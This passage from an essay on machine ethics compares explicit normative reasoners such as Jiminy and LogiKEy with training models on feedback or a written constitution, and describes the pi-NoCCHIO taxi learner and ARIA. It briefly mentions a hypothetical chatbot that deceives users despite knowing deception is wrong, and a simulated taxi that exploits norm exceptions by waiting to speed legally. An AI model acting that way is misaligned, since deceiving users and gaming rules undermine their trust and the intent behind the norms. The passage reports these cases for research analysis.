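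Choosing the stakeholders is also a value choice. Liao and colleagues want to include even people who merely share an environment with a system. In the house example, however, the teenager and the parents count as one stakeholder. The parents contribute three norms, while the teenager, who has the most to lose, contributes one claim about medical use. A visiting friend who was also smoking would have no say. The order of submission can matter too. The 2019 paper points out that a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

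Stakeholders also have to foresee the situations that will need norms. By the 2023 definition, a situation is morally sensitive only if it meets the conditions of at least one norm. If it meets none, the agent carries on with its ordinary program. Jiminy therefore treats an unforeseen danger the same way as a harmless situation, and nothing alerts a human that a norm is missing.

Liao and colleagues reply that the law has the same limitation. Legislators cannot predict every danger, so they amend the law as new ones appear, and engineers can likewise amend a normative system offline. Stakeholders can scrutinize one another's norms for bias, and Jiminy's priority rules offer further protection. A stakeholder also cannot win priority by relying on its own disputed claim. In an extended abstract, also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues add that designers could not settle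 every case in advance, because stakeholders may join or leave during a system's lifetime. Keeping their norms separate also lets people trace who supported which decision.

The comparison with law is only partly fair, because a legal system also has judges, who can deal with a new situation before anyone amends the statute. Jiminy has no equivalent while the machine is running. Public scrutiny helps only if someone who finds a bad norm can get it changed.

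The most direct published criticism comes from van der Torre's own group. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that van der Torre supervised, Alcaraz (2026) writes that top-down methods, which he says include Jiminy at least to some extent, often struggle in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. People often have to write the norms by hand, and Alcaraz thinks it may be even harder to find all the exceptions, and the exceptions to those exceptions. He warns that this could drastically limit where the approach is usable. Alcaraz has worked closely with these systems and wants to build on them, though he is not neutral, because his thesis offers a remedy for the problem. The examples support him, since the speaker needs six norms, a list of conflicts and three priority rules to handle a single dilemma.

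Even with complete norms, ties can remain after the last stage. Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy could then leave the agent free to choose, or pass on the obligations from a largest possible group of extensions that do not conflict. The first option would remove the check on the agent in the cases Jiminy could not resolve. The extended abstract proposes default decisions for such cases, but someone would again have to choose them in advance.

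Pardo and colleagues also concede that stakeholders have no control over how Jiminy uses their norms. They propose a "Dialogue Jiminy", in which software representatives of the stakeholders try to persuade one another, and language models translate between everyday language and formal rules. The University of Luxembourg has a project on it, DJ4ME. Stakeholders would gain a more active role, but more skilled representatives would have an advantage, and a manufacturer could probably afford a better one than a family could.

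### When the norm itself is vague

Stakeholders can agree on a norm and still disagree about when it applies. At the Dagstuhl seminar, whose report Ciabattoni and colleagues edited, Louise Dennis described how she, Joe Collenette and Michael Fisher had formalised the UK Highway Code. One rule is to "be considerate to other road users", which implicitly relies on social norms. A driver who waits behind a slow cyclist is being considerate to the cyclist, but perhaps not to the drivers queuing behind. The Code also distinguishes rules that drivers legally "must" obey from rules they "should" obey, so a faithful encoding has to distinguish them too.

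This vagueness, which people must resolve case by case, is called open texture. Benzmüller and colleagues admit that LogiKEy "does not eliminate the open-texture challenge". They propose that logicians, legal and ethical experts, and practitioners use the tools to explore precise readings of a vague term for a particular application. For "considerate", the team might try a minimum passing distance and discover that it forbids overtaking on most country lanes. The provers can expose readings with unacceptable consequences, but several reasonable readings may survive, and the team has to pick one. Lawmakers sometimes leave a term vague on purpose so that people can interpret it in context, and fixing one reading removes that flexibility.

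Assadi and Inverardi (2026) argue in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* that a logic with only true and false is too coarse for ethically sensitive situations. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In their example, a care robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed. If she is highly distressed, it should open them even if she is undressed.

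The user decides how much each kind of garment counts towards being dressed. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a dress 1 and socks 0.1, and the threshold for "dressed" is 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot opens the curtains. A T-shirt and socks add up to only 0.5, so it keeps them closed unless the user is highly distressed. Extra pairs of socks make no difference. The robot judges distress from heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, taking age into account.

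Scores handle borderline cases better than a simple yes or no, but the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so its action depends heavily on where the threshold is set. The user can reasonably set it, because the privacy at stake is hers. The owner of a self-driving car, however, has no authority to decide how much consideration for other road users is enough.

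## How does this compare with training from data, and can the two be combined?

A system that learns from examples does not need anybody to define "considerate" or set a threshold for it. The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict text. People or other AI models then compare possible answers, and developers train the models to make the preferred kind more likely. The standard of good behaviour is implicit in the comparisons.

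Some developers also write the standard down. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. The company published its first constitution in 2023, and the news site Storyboard18 contrasts this approach with relying mainly on human feedback. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. The constitution includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but mostly favours principles over rigid rules. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that its primary audience is Claude itself and that it explains the reasons behind the values.

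A user or a lawyer can read and dispute such a document, so training can now offer part of what van der Torre asks for. However, the running system does not use logic to derive its decisions from the text.

Markovich, Najjar and van der Torre compare formal and data-driven methods in *New-Generation AIs Reasoning about Norms and Values*. They concede that formal specifications often fail to match the situation an agent senses, and that data-driven methods adapt more easily to changing circumstances than the "often brittle traditional approaches". They object that data-driven methods need large datasets that represent society's values, and that people cannot understand how the methods work internally. The table below compares the two approaches on four other points and does not come from their paper.

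| | Training on feedback or principles | Explicit normative reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the norm | The model's weights, mixed with everything else it has learnt | Formulas, separate from the planner |
| What the check covers, and when | Samples of behaviour, mostly during training and in tests before release | Each critical action, just before the system carries it out |
| Guarantee | None for a particular action; tests give statistical evidence | The verdict follows from the norms and the facts supplied |
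| Unforeseen cases | The model generalises from its training, well or badly | If no norm applies, the action goes ahead |

Training has its clearest advantage in unforeseen cases. A language model may respond sensibly to a danger that nobody wrote a norm for, while Jiminy would not detect it. It seems too strong to say, as Pardo and colleagues do, that formal methods are necessary because norms often conflict. A language model asked about the smart speaker's dilemma will usually give a decision and some reasons without any formal method, though nothing shows that the stated reasons produced the decision.

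### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Jan Broersen of Utrecht University raised a related problem in 2023, at the Dagstuhl seminar that Ciabattoni and colleagues report on. Language models can answer ethical questions, which he counted as a weak form of ethical knowledge. He argued that they cannot be using this knowledge as a basis for their own behaviour, and called this an "ethical knowledge disconnect". He thought the methods then used to give chatbots ethical guardrails did little to solve it. He also suggested that the disconnect might extend to other kinds of knowledge, with implications for robots built on language models.

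Broersen described trying to force ChatGPT into a performative contradiction, in which a speaker's act conflicts with what the speaker says. A chatbot might explain why deceiving users is wrong and then deceive one. This would show that its knowledge didn't guide its conduct on that occasion, but it might still do so on others, since people also do things they know to be wrong.

Training on written principles answers part of the argument. When a model ranks two responses by their honesty, it has to apply what it knows about honesty, and the ranking then influences how the trained model behaves. Yet nothing forces the trained model to consult the principle before it acts. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026* (2026), Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to be open about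 the differences.

An ethical reasoner would deal with the gap from outside, by checking planned actions without relying on the planner's knowledge. The planner could remain as disconnected as Broersen fears, and any bad action the reasoner missed would go ahead.

### Principles from ethics, facts from observation

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make an independent argument for combining the approaches. They object that learning values from human behaviour is an attempt to derive what people ought to do from what they actually do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist and misogynistic remarks. Better teachers would not fully solve the problem, because research has found biases even in the judgments of professional ethicists. Choosing good training data also requires independent principles.

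The objection applies more to learning from behaviour than to training on a constitution, whose writers choose the principles instead of inferring them from data. But a model learns what a word like "harm" means largely from human text, so some of the same biases could return when it interprets the principles.

In the hybrid that Kim and colleagues propose, ethics supplies a test and observation determines whether an action passes it. They illustrate it with a thief in a shop:

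1. The agent states its action plan, including its reasons: "I want an item on display and can get away with stealing it, so I will steal it."
2. An ethical principle turns the plan into a test proposition. Under the generalization principle, the agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone with these reasons could act the same way while the reasons still held.
3. Observation or machine learning determines whether the proposition is true. If everyone stole, shops would install better security and the thief could no longer get away with it. The proposition is false, so the plan is unethical.

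If C stands for the reasons and A for the action, the test for an agent a is ◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)). P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons to justify the action.

Kim and colleagues add two principles, one about maximising utility and one about respecting other people's autonomy. The utility principle offers a way to handle vague norms such as "be considerate". In some countries drivers expect others to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, and make allowances. Elsewhere the same move could cause an accident. The principle is the same in both places, and data about drivers' expectations determine what it requires.

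Whether a plan passes the generalization test depends on the reasons included in it. A plan to use an ambulance's siren on every trip, just to arrive sooner, fails if drivers would learn to ignore sirens, while a plan to use it only in emergencies would presumably pass. A neural planner does not come with a list of its reasons, so Kim and colleagues accept that the part of the system that makes ethically relevant decisions must be rule-based. This is stricter than the LogiKEy design, which accepts suggestions from any planner. Kim and colleagues do not defend their ethical principles in the paper, so a critic can accept the method but reject the principles.

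### Training a taxi with stakeholders' arguments

In his doctoral thesis, Alcaraz combines the approaches differently, using explicit norms to train a learner. He argues that bottom-up methods work well in complex environments but don't guarantee what the system has learnt. The system might favour some norms over others or deliberately break one, and its opacity makes this hard to detect.

His design, π-NoCCHIO, uses argumentation to judge behaviour and reinforcement learning to produce it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. The design draws on Jiminy, on an earlier framework that Alcaraz developed with colleagues, and on a norm-guided learner by Emery Neufeld. In the running example, a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. During training, the system processes the result of each action as follows:

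1. Software turns the situation into facts, such as "the taxi has stopped", "it is on the road" and "there is parking within 40 metres".
2. Models of the stakeholders, called avatars, turn the facts into arguments about whether each norm applies. The taxi company's avatar argues that the ban on stopping on the road has an exception for taxis. The law's avatar replies that the exception fails because there is parking nearby.
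3. The system combines the arguments and computes the grounded extension. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the exception fails and the ban applies.
4. Since the taxi stopped anyway, it receives a violation signal of −1 in addition to its ordinary reward.
5. The learner updates two estimates for the action it took, Q_R for future reward and Q_V for future violations.

If two arguments in the third step attack each other, a ranking of stakeholders can break the tie. A norm that is still undecided does not count as applying, so the agent goes unpunished in doubtful cases.

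The update for reward is

Q_R(s, a) ← Q_R(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q_R(s′, a′) − Q_R(s, a)],

where s is the situation, a the action, R the reward just received and s′ the new situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The number α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The learner updates Q_V in the same way, with violations in place of rewards.

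When the trained taxi chooses an action, it first keeps the options with the fewest expected violations and then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz gives these values for a taxi that has to pick up a customer near a parking space:

| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

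The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. A simpler design would subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but with a penalty of 30, stopping on the road would still score 70 and be chosen. Alcaraz rejects penalties because a large enough reward could always outweigh them.

The avatars evaluate an action by its results, so the learner can discover that a lawful step now leads to an unavoidable violation later. Jiminy approves or rejects actions in advance, so it cannot learn this. With the avatars, however, the learner has to break norms to learn about them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

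Alcaraz tested the design in a simulated town of 10 × 10 squares. The taxi chose among four directions and two speeds. It earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost a point for each time step, or half a point if it drove fast. Three norms prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, with exceptions disputed in arguments made on behalf of the taxi company and the law. One passenger waited on the road. The taxi could collect another from a parking spot, but it lost five points for doing so.

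After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, the taxi committed no violations and scored 77. The best possible score without a violation was 79, and the taxi fell short because it could not predict exactly when morning would end and its exception to the ban on stopping would begin. In a second version, with different rewards, it reached the maximum of 140.5 without a violation by waiting for the evening, when a late taxi may speed. This illustrates that learners can exploit norms as well as rewards. In a third version, the speed limit sometimes applied regardless of exceptions, to simulate human intervention, and the taxi learned to comply. A fourth version had a short cut across the pavement, which only a variant of the agent that tolerated one violation took.

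These results show that the parts work together in a very small world where the program supplies every fact. Alcaraz compared only the strict and tolerant variants of his own agent, so the results don't establish whether the design beats a simpler one. He acknowledges that the design has no formal guarantees about the agent's behaviour, and that it may not learn well enough with deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks to handle larger environments.

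Alcaraz proposes removing the avatars after training to protect the stakeholders' private information. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms had applied. An operator can still switch some norms on or off, but the taxi cannot follow a norm that was absent from its training. The deployed system therefore loses two advantages of the ethical reasoner: the check before each critical action and rules that people can revise without retraining. An engineer could keep a separate ethical reasoner in the taxi, but this would require more computation and reduce privacy. The LogiKEy paper already expresses hope for a planner with ethical competence of its own, and π-NoCCHIO is one way to train it.

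### Learning norms and exceptions from data

Somebody still has to write the norms and their exceptions. Companies may have the staff for this, but ordinary users often lack the time and expertise. Markovich and colleagues add that many moral and social norms are unwritten, and that people are sometimes unaware of the values behind them.

Alcaraz reviews methods that extract norms from behaviour or text. Methods that only observe behaviour may miss a prohibition if everyone obeys it, and some cannot distinguish a personal habit from a social norm. He describes Norms Miner, a tool that extracts norms from software developers' bug reports. Its recall was 0.74 and its precision 0.73, meaning it missed about a quarter of the norms and about a quarter of those it reported were wrong. A person would have to check its output before a machine used it.

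His own algorithm, ARIA, starts from a known norm and searches for the exceptions. Its input is a table of past cases, each with its circumstances and the decision taken, and it treats each possible circumstance as an argument. ARIA begins with a graph that contains only the decision and adds attacks one at a time, searching for the graph that correctly predicts the decision in the most cases. If two graphs make the same number of errors, it chooses the one with fewer attacks.

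Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classification method, on six public datasets. He trained both on 70% of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% |
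| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5% | 94.3% |

ARIA's average accuracy across the six datasets is 91.5%, compared with 89.5% for the baseline, but its lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. Without that data, the baseline leads by 95.9% to 93.9%. A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for a graph that people can read. However, none of the datasets is about norms, so these results provide little evidence of how well ARIA finds exceptions to norms.

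A more relevant test used 200 cases based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. ARIA's graph predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly. In one scenario, its justification for saving two people over five was that only the two were crossing legally and the number of children was the same. This clearly describes a pattern in people's choices, but it does not establish that a car ought to follow that pattern. Kim and colleagues make the same objection to learning ethics from behaviour.

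Two talks at the Dagstuhl seminar suggested other ways to reduce the work. Ilaria Canavotto, with John Horty and Eric Pacuit, proposed building up norms case by case, as common-law courts do with precedents, and discussed a robot childminder as an application. A new decision would add to the norms, which could help with unforeseen situations. Mehdi Dastani and his colleagues use records of agents' behaviour to revise existing norms. The revised norms were significantly better than the originals at distinguishing behaviour that served the system's objectives from behaviour that did not.

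Language models could also help to translate legal and ethical texts into formulas. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) pairs language models with formal logic to make their reasoning verifiable, and treats the logic as adjustable, much as LogiKEy does. To translate such texts, a model has to recognise which sentences state norms. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines how words such as "must" affect language models' normative judgments, and notes that deontic logic also has difficulty capturing context. For example, "You must be tired" imposes no duty, but a model that relied on the word "must" alone would treat it as if it did. Tests such as the benchmark in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) could help developers decide whether to trust a model with this work, since a theorem prover would not catch a mistranslation of the law that was logically consistent.

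### The facts behind a proof

Even with a perfect translation, the machine still needs correct facts. In the taxi example, the verdict on stopping depends on five facts: the taxi has stopped, it is on the road, it is a taxi, there is parking within 40 metres, and at least ten spaces are free. If a perception system got each of these right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 95% of the time. Some errors would not matter, but if it mistook a full car park for an empty one, the machine would wrongly find a violation, and a proof checker would not detect the mistake.

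Alcaraz suggests that a classifier or a language model could extract such facts from images, sound or text, but this would take more resources and be harder to set up. He calls extracting symbols from continuous environments a long-term problem in AI. Kim and colleagues' method also depends on accurate information, since a misleading survey of drivers could make a dangerous manoeuvre pass the test.

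If a sensor fails once, an ethical reasoner gives one wrong verdict, and a record of the facts it used can help an engineer find the fault. But if the software that labels situations for π-NoCCHIO makes the same mistake throughout training, the taxi learns the wrong behaviour and keeps it after the avatars are removed. Investigators who reconnected the avatars after an accident would need an independent source of facts, because the faulty software would lead the avatars to the same wrong verdict.
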